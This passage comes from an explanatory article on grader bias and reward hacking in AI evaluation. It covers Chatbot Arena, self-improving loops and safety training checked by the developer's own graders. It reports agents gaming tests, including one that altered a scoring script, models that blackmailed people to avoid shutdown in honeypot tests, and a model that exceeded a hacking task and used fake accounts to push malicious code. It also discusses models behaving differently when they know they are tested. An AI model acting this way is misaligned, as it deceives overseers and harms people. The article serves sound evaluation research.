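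Meta denied training on test sets, which would have been a different problem. Its departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

The fall from second to 32nd shows that voters liked one version much more than the other, but it doesn't measure home-field advantage, because the experimental version may have been better in some respects. Small differences in score can also separate many ranks, as The Decoder points out. Finding how much of the gain was false would require testing both versions on tasks with checkable answers.

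### Choosing the best of many private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 private Meta variants on Chatbot Arena in the period before the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Developers could see each variant's score and then publish only the model they preferred. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies on the leaderboard.

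This is best-of-several selection with people as the training evaluator, and it can inflate a score through luck as well as bias. To measure the effect of luck, the team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

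The identical copies each had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a 17-point difference between them is unsurprising. The difference still matters if a developer can discard the lower score. If these are the usual 95% margins, publishing the better of two identical models' scores raises the published score by about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 raises it by about 21. Both gains shrink as the models receive more votes.

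The paper also simulated the advantage, but its figures are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20. Arena replied that the result depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and said this gain would fade to zero as new votes arrived. It also said that any developer could submit several variants and that its rules had been public since March 2024.

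Arena is right that new votes remove luck, but they leave any bias that voters share. Arena argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model, which is true only if voters' preferences accurately measure quality. Willison separately objected that Arena's first, shorter reply did not address the incentive to submit dozens of variants and keep the unsuccessful scores hidden.

### Training on the voters' questions

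Developers also receive data from the tests. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data on the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. The data help a developer anticipate what voters will ask. In a sample of prompts from the site, 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To estimate how much this access helps, the team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from Chatbot Arena. They compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge, and tested general knowledge with MMLU.

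| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the model's general knowledge did not improve. Arena objected that no human had voted on these answers, so the experiment can't show how far the model would have climbed on the leaderboard. The objection is sound, although Arena-Hard's rankings agree closely with those from human votes in ordinary comparisons.

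A model can get better at answering open-ended requests without learning more facts, so flat MMLU scores don't prove that the gain was false either. The experiment shows that data from the site help with similar questions. Separating skill from persuasive style would require checking the answers.

Surge AI, a company with a commercial interest in alternatives to public voting, re-examined 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, voters preferred an answer with an invented line from *The Wizard of Oz*. The 52% figure is hard to interpret because some disagreements may be about taste rather than fact. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues more broadly that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users and provide little information about performance in long tasks with real consequences.

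### What Arena has changed

Arena has responded mainly by labelling and adjusting scores. Since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a model tested anonymously before release carries a "preliminary" tag until enough new votes arrive. The tag addresses the risk that a model was chosen for release because of a lucky score.

Under the policy Arena updated on 30 April 2026, developers can still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant early. Arena also gives them conversation data for improving their models. The older *Chatbot Arena Policy*, from LMArena, offered samples of up to 20% of the votes, while the 2026 policy gives no percentage. A model that appears on the leaderboard shortly before its public release must now be identical to the released version, a rule that addresses the confusion over Llama 4.

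In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons that interrupt an ordinary chat. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to its statistical model. Such a term can correct a bias that someone has identified and can record as a variable, but a tendency to believe confident mistakes is harder to capture.

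Other changes alter what the site measures. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models that carry out tasks. It bases the rankings on signs such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask for another attempt. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims to have finished a task.

These signals measure taste less directly than a vote does, but they have their own errors. A user may download a file without noticing that it is wrong. Arena's simple rules for detecting failed commands sometimes flagged correct tests as failures. So in October, Arena replaced the rules with an LLM judge, which could bring back the problems of model-based grading.

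Arena has also sold detailed evaluations to AI developers, including companies it ranks, and to other businesses since September 2025. Its annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, and investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Arena therefore has a financial interest in developers' goodwill, as well as in its reputation for accuracy.

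### When human raters are an independent reference

Recruiting different people removes the effect of individual quirks, but most people share many weaknesses. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the reading models misled raters who had not supplied the ratings used in training. More raters of the same kind would have made the approval rate more precise but not more accurate.

Time probably matters a great deal. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, but the raters had only three minutes. The people who established the correct answers had no time limit. But giving more time to the people who supply training ratings may not be enough. One of the reading models was trained on ratings made without a time limit, and it still caused the largest rise in raters' errors. The reward model may also have introduced errors.

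Expertise helps evaluators when it lets them recognize the kind of error that training has made harder to see. Professional translators can notice an invented detail that other readers miss because the translation is fluent. The programmers had Python experience but still accepted almost half of the trained model's wrong programs. Arena's Expert leaderboard, added in November 2025, selects the 5.5% of prompts that seem most demanding, but the people who vote on the answers aren't necessarily experts.

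Access to the answer can make up for an evaluator's limited time or skill. A programmer who had the results of all 34 tests would not have to guess whether two or three simple ones were enough. Readers would have needed someone other than the model to choose the relevant lines of the passage. A reference answer helps less in open-ended work, as is also the case with LLM judges.

The question put to raters also matters. Asking which answer they prefer encourages them to reward flattery, while asking them to mark every factual error focuses them on accuracy. But a better question can't replace the other safeguards. Wen and colleagues asked raters whether answers were correct and paid them more for correct verdicts, yet the raters still approved most of the trained model's wrong answers on the reading task.

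To check whether training has made a system better at misleading its raters, a developer can include some questions with known answers and compare how often raters accept wrong answers from the original and trained systems. With 100 wrong answers from each, the margin of error on the difference is at most about 14 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a rise like the 24 points in the reading task, but a rise of 10 points could go unnoticed.

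## Self-improving systems and the graders that select their changes

OpenAI's staff had to weigh user ratings against testers' doubts before releasing the GPT-4o update. In a self-improving system, software makes such choices automatically, sometimes more than a hundred times in a row, and a grader's score usually settles each one. A typical loop has four steps:

1. A proposer, usually a language model, suggests changes to a system's prompts, code, training data or weights.
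2. The changed system attempts a set of tasks.
3. A grader scores the results.
4. If the score beats the current version's, the changed system becomes the current version and the loop starts again.

Researchers speak of recursive self-improvement when the system should also get better at making further improvements.

### One loop in detail

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) improved the prompts of an agent that searches a collection of articles and writes reports with citations. GPT-5.4 ran the agent. Two smaller OpenAI models judged whether each cited source was relevant and supported the claim, and a program checked that the cited page existed. A wrong answer reduced the score to zero. GPT-5.5 read the agent's work and the grader's comments, then rewrote one of the agent's two prompts.

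The loop produced six new versions of the prompts. On the 24 tasks used to choose among them, the best version raised the score from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On 500 new tasks about other topics, its gain was only 0.079. Two repeats of the whole loop gave gains of 0.290 and 0.147 on the selection tasks, and 0.130 and 0.112 on the new ones.

GPT-5.5 had copied answers to training questions into the prompts, and this material made up nearly half of the winning version. The copying doesn't explain the gap, because even on the exact training questions the new prompts raised the score by only 0.090, about as much as on new topics. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to using few tasks and a noisy judge to choose among versions.

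The OpenAI models that selected the prompts also scored their success, including on the new tasks, so the gain of 0.079 could still include bias.

### How often developers check

Chen and colleagues, whose additive model separates luck from bias, also counted how often researchers check for either. They searched the preprint server arXiv, up to 17 October 2026, for papers that mention recursive self-improvement in the title or abstract. Of the 173 papers they found, 114 reported running a loop and evaluating the result, and 90 of those described their own loop as recursive self-improvement.

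Among the 90 studies:

- 90% reported some evaluation beyond the tasks that guided development.
- 60% reported an evaluation on tasks that had played no part in selection.
- 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and evaluated the results outside the loop.

The first figure is on the high side because it includes 14 studies that also used the evaluation tasks to make choices, such as which version to report, and eight that didn't explain how the two sets of tasks were related.

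The second figure is probably too high as well. An LLM-based assistant proposed the original classifications, and a human coder then classified a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the assistant's answers. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 items. A third reader, who didn't know which answers were the human's, sided with the human on 174 of the 177. In the corrected sample, 22 eligible studies called their loop recursive self-improvement. Of these, 45% used tasks that had played no part in selection, and 14% evaluated repeated runs.

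The classification was much more reliable for repeated runs than for separate tasks. Cohen's kappa between the assistant and the human coder was 0.87 for repeated runs and 0.36 for separate tasks, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The assistant recorded separate tasks for 66% of the sampled studies, but the corrected figure was 41%. Both figures include studies that mention recursive self-improvement only as motivation. Chen and colleagues revised the rules after seeing the disagreements, but no human checked most classifications outside the sample.

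A better final system also doesn't show that a loop has become better at making improvements. Of the 90 studies, 26 claimed that their loop had become better at this, but only four gave an earlier and a later version of the improver the same starting system and the same budget. In one of those four, the later version added 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the original.

### Independent graders and gains that did not transfer

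Chen and colleagues also recorded who or what graded the evaluations outside development, as the table shows.

| Grader | Tasks with checkable results (65 studies) | Open-ended or mixed tasks (25 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Executed tests, simulator or other environment | 33 | 0 |
| Reference labels | 24 | 0 |
| Human raters only | 0 | 1 |
| Model judge from another family only | 0 | 4 |
| Mixture of graders | 4 | 15 |
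| No such evaluation | 4 | 5 |

The first three rows, totaling 58 studies, are the closest available count of independent graders. But a grader's type doesn't guarantee its independence, as Chen and colleagues point out. For example, a simulator can contain the same loophole in development and in the final test. The count also includes studies whose evaluation tasks had influenced selection. For open-ended tasks, where model judges are hardest to check, only one study relied on human raters alone.

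In 24 of the 114 studies, researchers reported gains that carried over only partly or not at all to an outside evaluation. In 11 of these, the development score and the outside evaluation gave conflicting results for the same systems. In five, the gain shrank or didn't extend to a new domain, and in seven it reversed in later rounds or failed to recur across runs. In the remaining study, the evolved agent had altered a held-out scoring script. Six of the 24 cases concerned a baseline, a rejected candidate or a variant of the proposed method, not the proposed method itself.

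Most of the 90 studies would not have revealed such a problem, because 64 didn't report development and outside scores in a form that allows a comparison. Of the other 26, 22 reported a divergence. This proportion is not a failure rate, because researchers may be more likely to publish both scores when the difference is interesting. The human coder and the assistant also agreed poorly on this item, with a kappa of 0.26.

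The cases have several causes, and few isolate a biased grader:

- A robotics loop ran for 123 rounds without once completing its target task, although it kept accepting new skills that had passed their tests. One test counted the robot's arm as having reached an object if it came within a spherical boundary, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the surface.
- ECG-RSI, a system for interpreting electrocardiograms, cut its error rate on the examples that guided it from 39.63% to 21.33% in three rounds. The gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then 0.38. The loop may have run out of improvements that apply elsewhere, which needs no bias in the grader.
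- In MASS, one language model served as agent, evaluator and optimiser. Scores from outside model judges rose, but results on two benchmarks with executable tests slipped from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1. This fits home-field advantage best, especially as one outside judge had also written the practice tasks. The executable benchmarks test different skills, however, so the judged gain could still be real.

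### Graders that change during the loop

Some loops also revise the grader, which makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. Suppose a grader gives the first version of a system 60 points. The loop then changes the grader, and the new grader gives the second version 70. If the new grader would also have given the first version 70, the 10-point increase came entirely from the change of grader.

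In 14 of the 90 studies, the system could change its own judge, rubric or tests. Eight of those studies reported no fixed outside reference for controlling the changes. Rescoring every saved version with one grader would make the scores comparable again, although that grader could still be biased.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which develops agents and their evaluators together, checks each new evaluator against fixed answers or human labels. These checks make the evaluators more trustworthy but not independent of the agents. Its evolved system for writing mathematical proofs appeared to outperform one designed by people, but the scoring panel included the system's own evolved grader. Without that grader, the evolved system scored 4.03 and the human-designed one 4.08. Other developers could run the same check with little extra work by reporting a panel's scores with and without the related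 grader.

### A stricter rule for accepting changes

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the part of the problem that comes from luck. Its rule, REUSE, lets a self-improving system use one evaluation set repeatedly while limiting the risk of a false promotion, which is an accepted change that doesn't improve performance on the wider range of tasks.

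A false promotion can happen because the best of several candidates was lucky, or because a long run includes many tests. It can also happen when the proposer sees how earlier candidates scored and tailors later ones to the quirks of the evaluation set. This third cause is harder to correct because ordinary statistical tests assume no such tailoring.

REUSE tells the proposer only which candidate, if any, it accepted. The evaluation set can therefore influence later proposals only through the record of decisions, and the number of possible records is limited. Sun and colleagues divide the permitted risk of error among all the comparisons that any possible record could lead to. Let α be the total risk, *t* the number of the current round, *p* the number of changes accepted so far and *K* the number of candidates under test. The number of possible records, *H*, is the number of ways to choose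 *p* of the previous *t* − 1 rounds, multiplied by *K* to the power *p*. Each comparison then receives a risk of

α / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × *H* × *K*]

On pass-or-fail tasks, REUSE counts only those where the candidate and the current version get different results. If neither is better, each should win about half of them. The rule accepts the candidate if its lead would be sufficiently unlikely to arise by chance.

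Suppose α is 5%, there is one candidate per round, and the two versions differ on 100 tasks. REUSE allots the first comparison a risk of 1.25%, split equally between the test and a separate estimate of the size of the improvement, so the candidate must win at least 63 of the 100 tasks. If REUSE accepts the first three candidates, the fourth must win at least 70. REUSE guarantees at least a 95% chance that every change accepted during the run is a real improvement, provided that the evaluation set played no part in development and fairly represents the wider range of tasks.

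For a live test, the team had Qwen2.5-7B adjust a program that predicts the type of forest cover on a plot of land. They tested each rule in 30 runs of 200 rounds and used 50,000 separate examples to measure whether each accepted change was a real improvement. The table gives results with an evaluation set of 2,000 examples.

| Rule for accepting changes | Changes accepted per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final real gain, in points | Overstatement of the gain, in points |
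|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score among eight candidates | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Best score, building on any of the top four versions | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| Separate 5% risk for every comparison | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% risk divided evenly over all comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

In this test, REUSE mainly made the record of improvements more trustworthy. The share of false promotions fell from as much as 20.7%, in the second row, to zero. But simply keeping the best score produced the same real gain as REUSE, and the overstatement was small, at less than half a point on a gain of about 7.

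The test doesn't isolate the effect of counting possible records, because dividing the risk evenly also produced no false promotions. REUSE progressed faster partly because it let the proposer build up several changes in a draft, using separate development data, before submitting it. A version without the draft accepted only one change per run with the same 2,000 examples.

A further experiment did isolate the effect of the test itself. With weaker screening of the drafts and 10,000 evaluation examples, REUSE rejected all nine candidates that were not improvements and accepted 47 that were. When the team accepted every submission without testing it, ten runs produced six false promotions.

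The forest data came with correct labels, so the grader had no bias to exploit. With a biased judge, REUSE would guarantee only that the judge's average score had really risen. REUSE could have certified the false rise in Zhou's self-play experiment as an improvement.

### An outside judge that found a larger gain

Lumer and colleagues also checked the graders for bias by rescoring 12 of the new tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, which had not been used to choose the prompts. The gain was 0.129 by Claude's scores and 0.069 by the OpenAI judges' scores. If Claude's scores were an independent reference on the same scale, the home-field advantage would be −0.060, which would mean that the OpenAI judges' scores understated the improvement.

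The result is evidence against the idea that the gain existed only by the OpenAI judges' standards, but 12 tasks are too few to establish how large the gain is. In the main test, the change in score had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across tasks, so an average over 12 tasks has a margin of error of about 0.18. The difference between two judges scoring the same reports should be less noisy, but the paper gives no margin of error for it. Claude may also use the scale differently or make some of the same errors as the other judges.

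One of the researchers labelled 48 pairs of claims and sources without seeing the judges' verdicts. On the 45 pairs compared for each question, Claude agreed with the researcher about relevance 91.1% of the time, and the OpenAI judge agreed 77.8% of the time. Each judge agreed with the researcher about factual support 80.0% of the time. These labels test the judges' accuracy but don't measure the gain from the new prompts.

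The other check needed no judge. On 200 new tasks, the average share of cited pages that existed in the collection rose from 82.7% to 91.3%, so at least that part of the improvement was real.

### A reward that was higher than the human ratings

*CogEvol* (2026), a report by the CogEvol Team at CogEvol Inc. and Tsinghua University, includes a comparison that suggests the opposite. The team trained models to create slides and interactive web pages for lessons. For the web pages, the training reward also served as the benchmark score. It combined verdicts from judges that read images with measurements from an automated browser that operated each page's controls.

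On 128 pages that a person also rated, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human rating 0.25, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The team attributes the difference to the rater using low scores more often. But the reward was sometimes lower than the human rating. It was zero for 18 pages that didn't respond to the user, and the rater gave 13 of them some credit.

The gap of 0.29 is a difference in level rather than in gains, so it can't measure home-field advantage. The pages came from two sizes of model, including a small one that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. To find out whether training widened the gap, people would need to rate pages a model made from the same prompts before and after training.

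The comparison shows that a reward of 0.54 can't be treated as a human rating of 0.54. Pages ranked similarly by reward and by human rating, with a rank correlation of 0.749. That figure may be somewhat inflated, because the team had used the same kind of agreement to choose the judges' prompts.

An earlier version of *CogEvol* offers stronger evidence of a reward going wrong. Its judges saw only still images, and the model learned to make games that looked convincing but didn't work. During this stage of training, game scores fell 9.7 points under the old reward and 36 points under the new one, which added the browser tests. Under the new reward, the model trained with the old reward scored 18.8 on games, and the model trained with the new reward scored 57.6.

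The 57.6 comes from the second model's own training evaluator, so it needs an outside check too. In small manual tests, 6 of 24 pages from an earlier build were unusable, compared with 3 of 30 from the new model, and all eight games in the second test were playable at the start. The prompts differed between the tests, so the comparison is rough.

On an outside benchmark of interactive explanations, the models trained with the old and new rewards scored nearly the same for overall quality, at 57.96 and 57.50 respectively. The number of pages that ran without browser errors rose from 116 to 123 out of 127 with the new reward. The benchmark covered computer-science topics instead of games, which may be why the new reward had so little effect on the main score.

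## Safety training assessed by the developer's own graders

Developers write down principles and have language models judge an AI system's behaviour against them, first to train the system and later to report how well behaved it is. They do this because no program can check whether a system gave honest advice or stayed within its authority in the way a browser test can check whether a web page responds to a click. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described using language models as judges for both purposes.

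### Grading against written principles

Anthropic introduced the basic method in 2022 under the name constitutional AI. Its reinforcement-learning stage has three steps:

1. The model in training writes two answers to a prompt, often one that asks for something harmful.
2. A language model reads both answers beside a written principle and picks the answer that fits it better.
3. Many such choices train a preference model, a type of reward model, which then supplies the reward.

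Written principles are easier to inspect and change than thousands of separate ratings, but the model learns the grader's interpretation of the principles. Suppose one principle is to respect users' choices, and the grader treats any disagreement as disrespect. Training will teach the model to agree too readily, and a later evaluator that interprets the principle the same way will give the model high marks.

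A model can also apply principles by editing training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic made a set of conversations in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. Claude wrote the dilemmas using sections of its constitution, Anthropic's document of principles for Claude, then revised them and drafted answers. It then reread each conversation beside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section.

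After training on the finished conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 took a harmful action in about 1% of Anthropic's tests, down from 22%. Most of that drop depended on the final rewriting, without which the rate was 19%. Leaving out the revision of the dilemmas raised the rate only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

### Where training and evaluation overlap

Anthropic also uses Claude to help check Claude. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Claude read the suspicious records. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers its models pose, includes Claude's review of the assessment.

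| Task | What did it |
|---|---|
| Writing and revising practice dilemmas | Claude |
| Rewriting training answers to fit the constitution | Claude |
| Removing unsuitable training answers | an LLM judge or the preference model |
| Reading records of tests and training for incidents | Claude |
| Reviewing the assessment of misalignment risk | Claude |

These tasks may not use the same version of Claude or the same instructions, so the table can't show how many errors the graders share. One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that they share some. When Kutasov and colleagues used the preference model to choose training answers, the result was even worse than with an ordinary LLM judge. They believe that the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging what an AI agent should do when acting on its own. If so, it couldn't correct Claude's mistake because it made the same one.

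A developer's automated check can miss incidents. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 records and reported three break-ins. While gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group, Anthropic found a set of records that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth break-in.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude read those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding four known cases is a weak test, because a search that catches each such incident only half the time would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from tests by the same partner with the same faulty setup, so the search may be less reliable for other kinds of incident.

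Training can also alter the evidence that a later grader reads. According to the blogger Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the risk report discloses that models' written reasoning was repeatedly exposed to grading during training. An evaluator who looks for bad intentions in that reasoning may then be reading text that an earlier grader helped shape.

### Tests that resemble the training

The 1% and 22% figures come from "honeypot" tests, which give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Kutasov and colleagues averaged the results of three such tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In earlier research using similar fictional scenarios, models from several companies blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

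Anthropic thinks a gap in its safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety data for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats in which the model used no tools. That had been enough when people used models mainly as chatbots, but it did not prepare them to act as agents that send emails and change files.

The obvious remedy was to train on similar situations, so the team had Claude generate tens of thousands of new honeypots and trained Sonnet 4 on answers that avoided the misbehavior they invited. In some versions, temporary instructions led Claude to also explain its ethical reasoning in the answers.

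| Added training data | Amount, in tokens | Harmful actions on the honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, answers that avoid the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, answers with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

On these tests, the last two datasets worked equally well. Anthropic also ran an automated audit of a wider range of behaviour, on which the model trained on advice improved but the models trained on honeypots did not. If the audit is a fair measure of general behaviour, the fall from 22% to 1% was almost no evidence of how the honeypot-trained model would behave elsewhere.

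Released models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial honeypots and almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But it misbehaved much more often in situations far from its training than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which were trained without such data. This comparison is less clear than the experiment because the models differ in many other ways. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on test-like situations is risky because it can stop a model from misbehaving in tests without doing much to stop it elsewhere.

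### Why a new scenario is not a new grader

The low honeypot score may have been accurate. The trained model may have stopped taking harmful actions in those situations, and careful human raters reading the same records might also have counted 1%. It would still be a mistake to assume that the model had become better behaved in general. Testing it in different scenarios could reveal that mistake in a way that changing the grader would not.

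The audit used unfamiliar scenarios, but it was still Anthropic's own automated system. The model learned to explain ethical choices from advice data that Claude had edited to fit its own reading of the constitution. If the audit's grader favors the same kind of explanation, it may overrate the model's answers. The honeypot tests are less vulnerable because they check whether the model took a specific action, such as sending a threat.

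Even the choice of scenarios may not be fully independent. In Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, AI agents create the situations used to test other models. An agent might leave out the same situations that the training data did.

Small changes to a test's wording can also change the results, and a test that uses only one wording would not show this. In the research-sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After training on documents about the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe, and the difference persisted even in Opus 4.5.

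The most convincing improvements came from training that looked nothing like the tests, so narrow rehearsal can't explain them. Training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In another experiment, the team added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety chats, and the model's honeypot results improved faster even though it didn't need the tools in those chats. A biased grader could still explain the gains, but it would have to misjudge many fairly concrete actions to produce the 46-point fall in the blackmail rate.

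### The same grader in different settings

Researchers outside the large laboratories have tested a different combination, keeping the training scenarios and changing the grader. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three settings:

- a therapy chatbot whose users have problems such as heavy drinking
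- a general chatbot whose users are thinking of starting something harmful, such as smoking
- a chatbot that answers political questions

Llama-3.1-8B supplied the reward by predicting how satisfied each simulated user would be. Half the users wanted encouragement or agreement, so a harmful answer could earn a high reward from them, but so could a safe one, for instance by asking thoughtful questions. GPT-4.1-mini then rated how strongly each answer encouraged the harmful behaviour or took the user's political side. The team chose a different model for this so that a policy could not score well merely by giving answers that its training judge rated highly.

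The main measure was the harm gap, the difference between harm ratings for users who wanted encouragement and for those who didn't. In the therapy setting, larger models had smaller gaps (rank correlation −0.84). In the advice and politics settings, larger models had larger gaps (0.81 and 0.72). Telling the general chatbot that it was a therapist removed the link between size and harm in the advice setting.

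Larger models appeared safer in tests of the therapy chatbot but less safe in tests of the general chatbot, so a developer who tested only one would have missed the reversal. GPT-4.1-mini was the evaluator throughout, so a change of grader can't explain it.

Existing safety benchmarks were mostly poor predictors of what training would do. A test of sycophancy predicted harm well in the advice setting, where the exploit was to tell users what they wanted to hear, but not in the therapy setting. Behaviour before training was no better a predictor, as three of the Qwen models started with a harm gap of zero and ended with very different ones.

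### Checking a safety judge against people

Eshuijs and colleagues also checked the evaluation judge. The three of them rated the harm in 150 answers, 50 from each setting, on a scale from 1 to 5, using the judge's definitions. They did not know which model had written an answer, how long that model had trained or what the judge had decided.

To compare the judge with people fairly, they set aside one person's ratings, averaged the other two people's, and measured how well the judge and the person set aside each agreed with that average. They repeated this for each person. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

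| Setting | Agreement among people | Agreement of the judge with people | Average harm rating by people | Average harm rating by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 0.723 | 0.680 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Advice | 0.796 | 0.640 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Politics | 0.767 | 0.844 | nearly equal | nearly equal |
| All | 0.807 | 0.786 | not given | not given |

Overall, the judge agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another. This figure is somewhat inflated because combining three settings with different levels of harm makes agreement easier. In the advice setting, the judge did clearly worse than a person, although 50 answers are too few for a precise estimate.

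The judge was also too lenient in both settings where users sought personal advice. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that a constant error doesn't affect the harm gap, because it lowers the ratings for both groups of users equally. But the averages fit a proportional error just as well as a constant one. Measured from the bottom of the scale, the judge's average harm rating was about 64% of the human average in the therapy setting (0.7 compared with 1.1) and 65% in the advice setting (1.5 compared with 2.3). If the judge misses about a third of the harm wherever it occurs, it also understates the harm gap by about a third.

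The human ratings can't show whether the judge is equally lenient with users who wanted encouragement and those who didn't, because 142 of the 150 rated answers went to the first group. Rating an equal number of answers to the second group would show this. The ranking of models would probably change little either way, because the judge put answers in much the same order as people did.

High agreement on a sample also doesn't rule out a bias that training can exploit, as the Meta and Yale experiment with small judges showed.

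The design of the harm study reduces this danger. The policies never trained on GPT-4.1-mini's scores, so they could exploit its errors only if the reward judge shared them. The sample also favoured answers from the last third of training, when any such exploit should be most common. A more direct test would compare the judge's ratings with people's on answers from before and after training, to see whether the judge was more lenient on the later ones.

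The team checked the Llama judge that supplied the reward only against Claude Sonnet 4.6, not against humans. The two models' scores were within one point on 12% of answers, compared with 82% for the harm ratings. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the vagueness of the task, since people want many different things from a chatbot. It remains unknown whether real users would have rewarded the same answers.

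The raters were also the study's authors and used the judge's definitions. They could show that the judge applied the definitions much as they did, but not that the definitions covered every important kind of harm. To check coverage, evaluators need to be free to choose their own questions, and they need what other human checks require, such as enough time and expertise.

### A test by a government institute

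The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) changed both the scenario and the evaluator when it tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to the technology site XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

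The nine in 43 figure shows what the model could do in a setting its developer had not designed. It is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves for ordinary customers, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

Anthropic and AISI later published separate investigations. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised the test. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone, which makes any grader's verdict harder to interpret.

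### METR's review of the risk report

Outside experts can also examine a developer's whole argument for safety instead of running another test. METR did this with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

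Tests of behaviour are only one part of Anthropic's argument for that rating. The report also argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that known faults are unlikely to cause great harm, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining danger. As evidence that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, it cites the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and an analysis of how the current models were made. It lists models' awareness of being tested as one limitation.

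Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities and much less on Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

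METR and Anthropic thus agreed on the rating but differed on how much the evidence about alignment proved. That difference will matter more if a future model is capable of causing a catastrophe, because METR's main reason for reassurance will no longer apply and the case for safety will depend more heavily on the tests and safeguards that METR found inadequate.

METR reviewed an internal version of Anthropic's report that contained examples Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

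Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal report. They could assess Anthropic's reasoning and the evidence it chose to include, but they could not rerun the tests or check the graders' verdicts against a fresh sample of records. If a grader had missed a type of misconduct, the report would probably have left it out.

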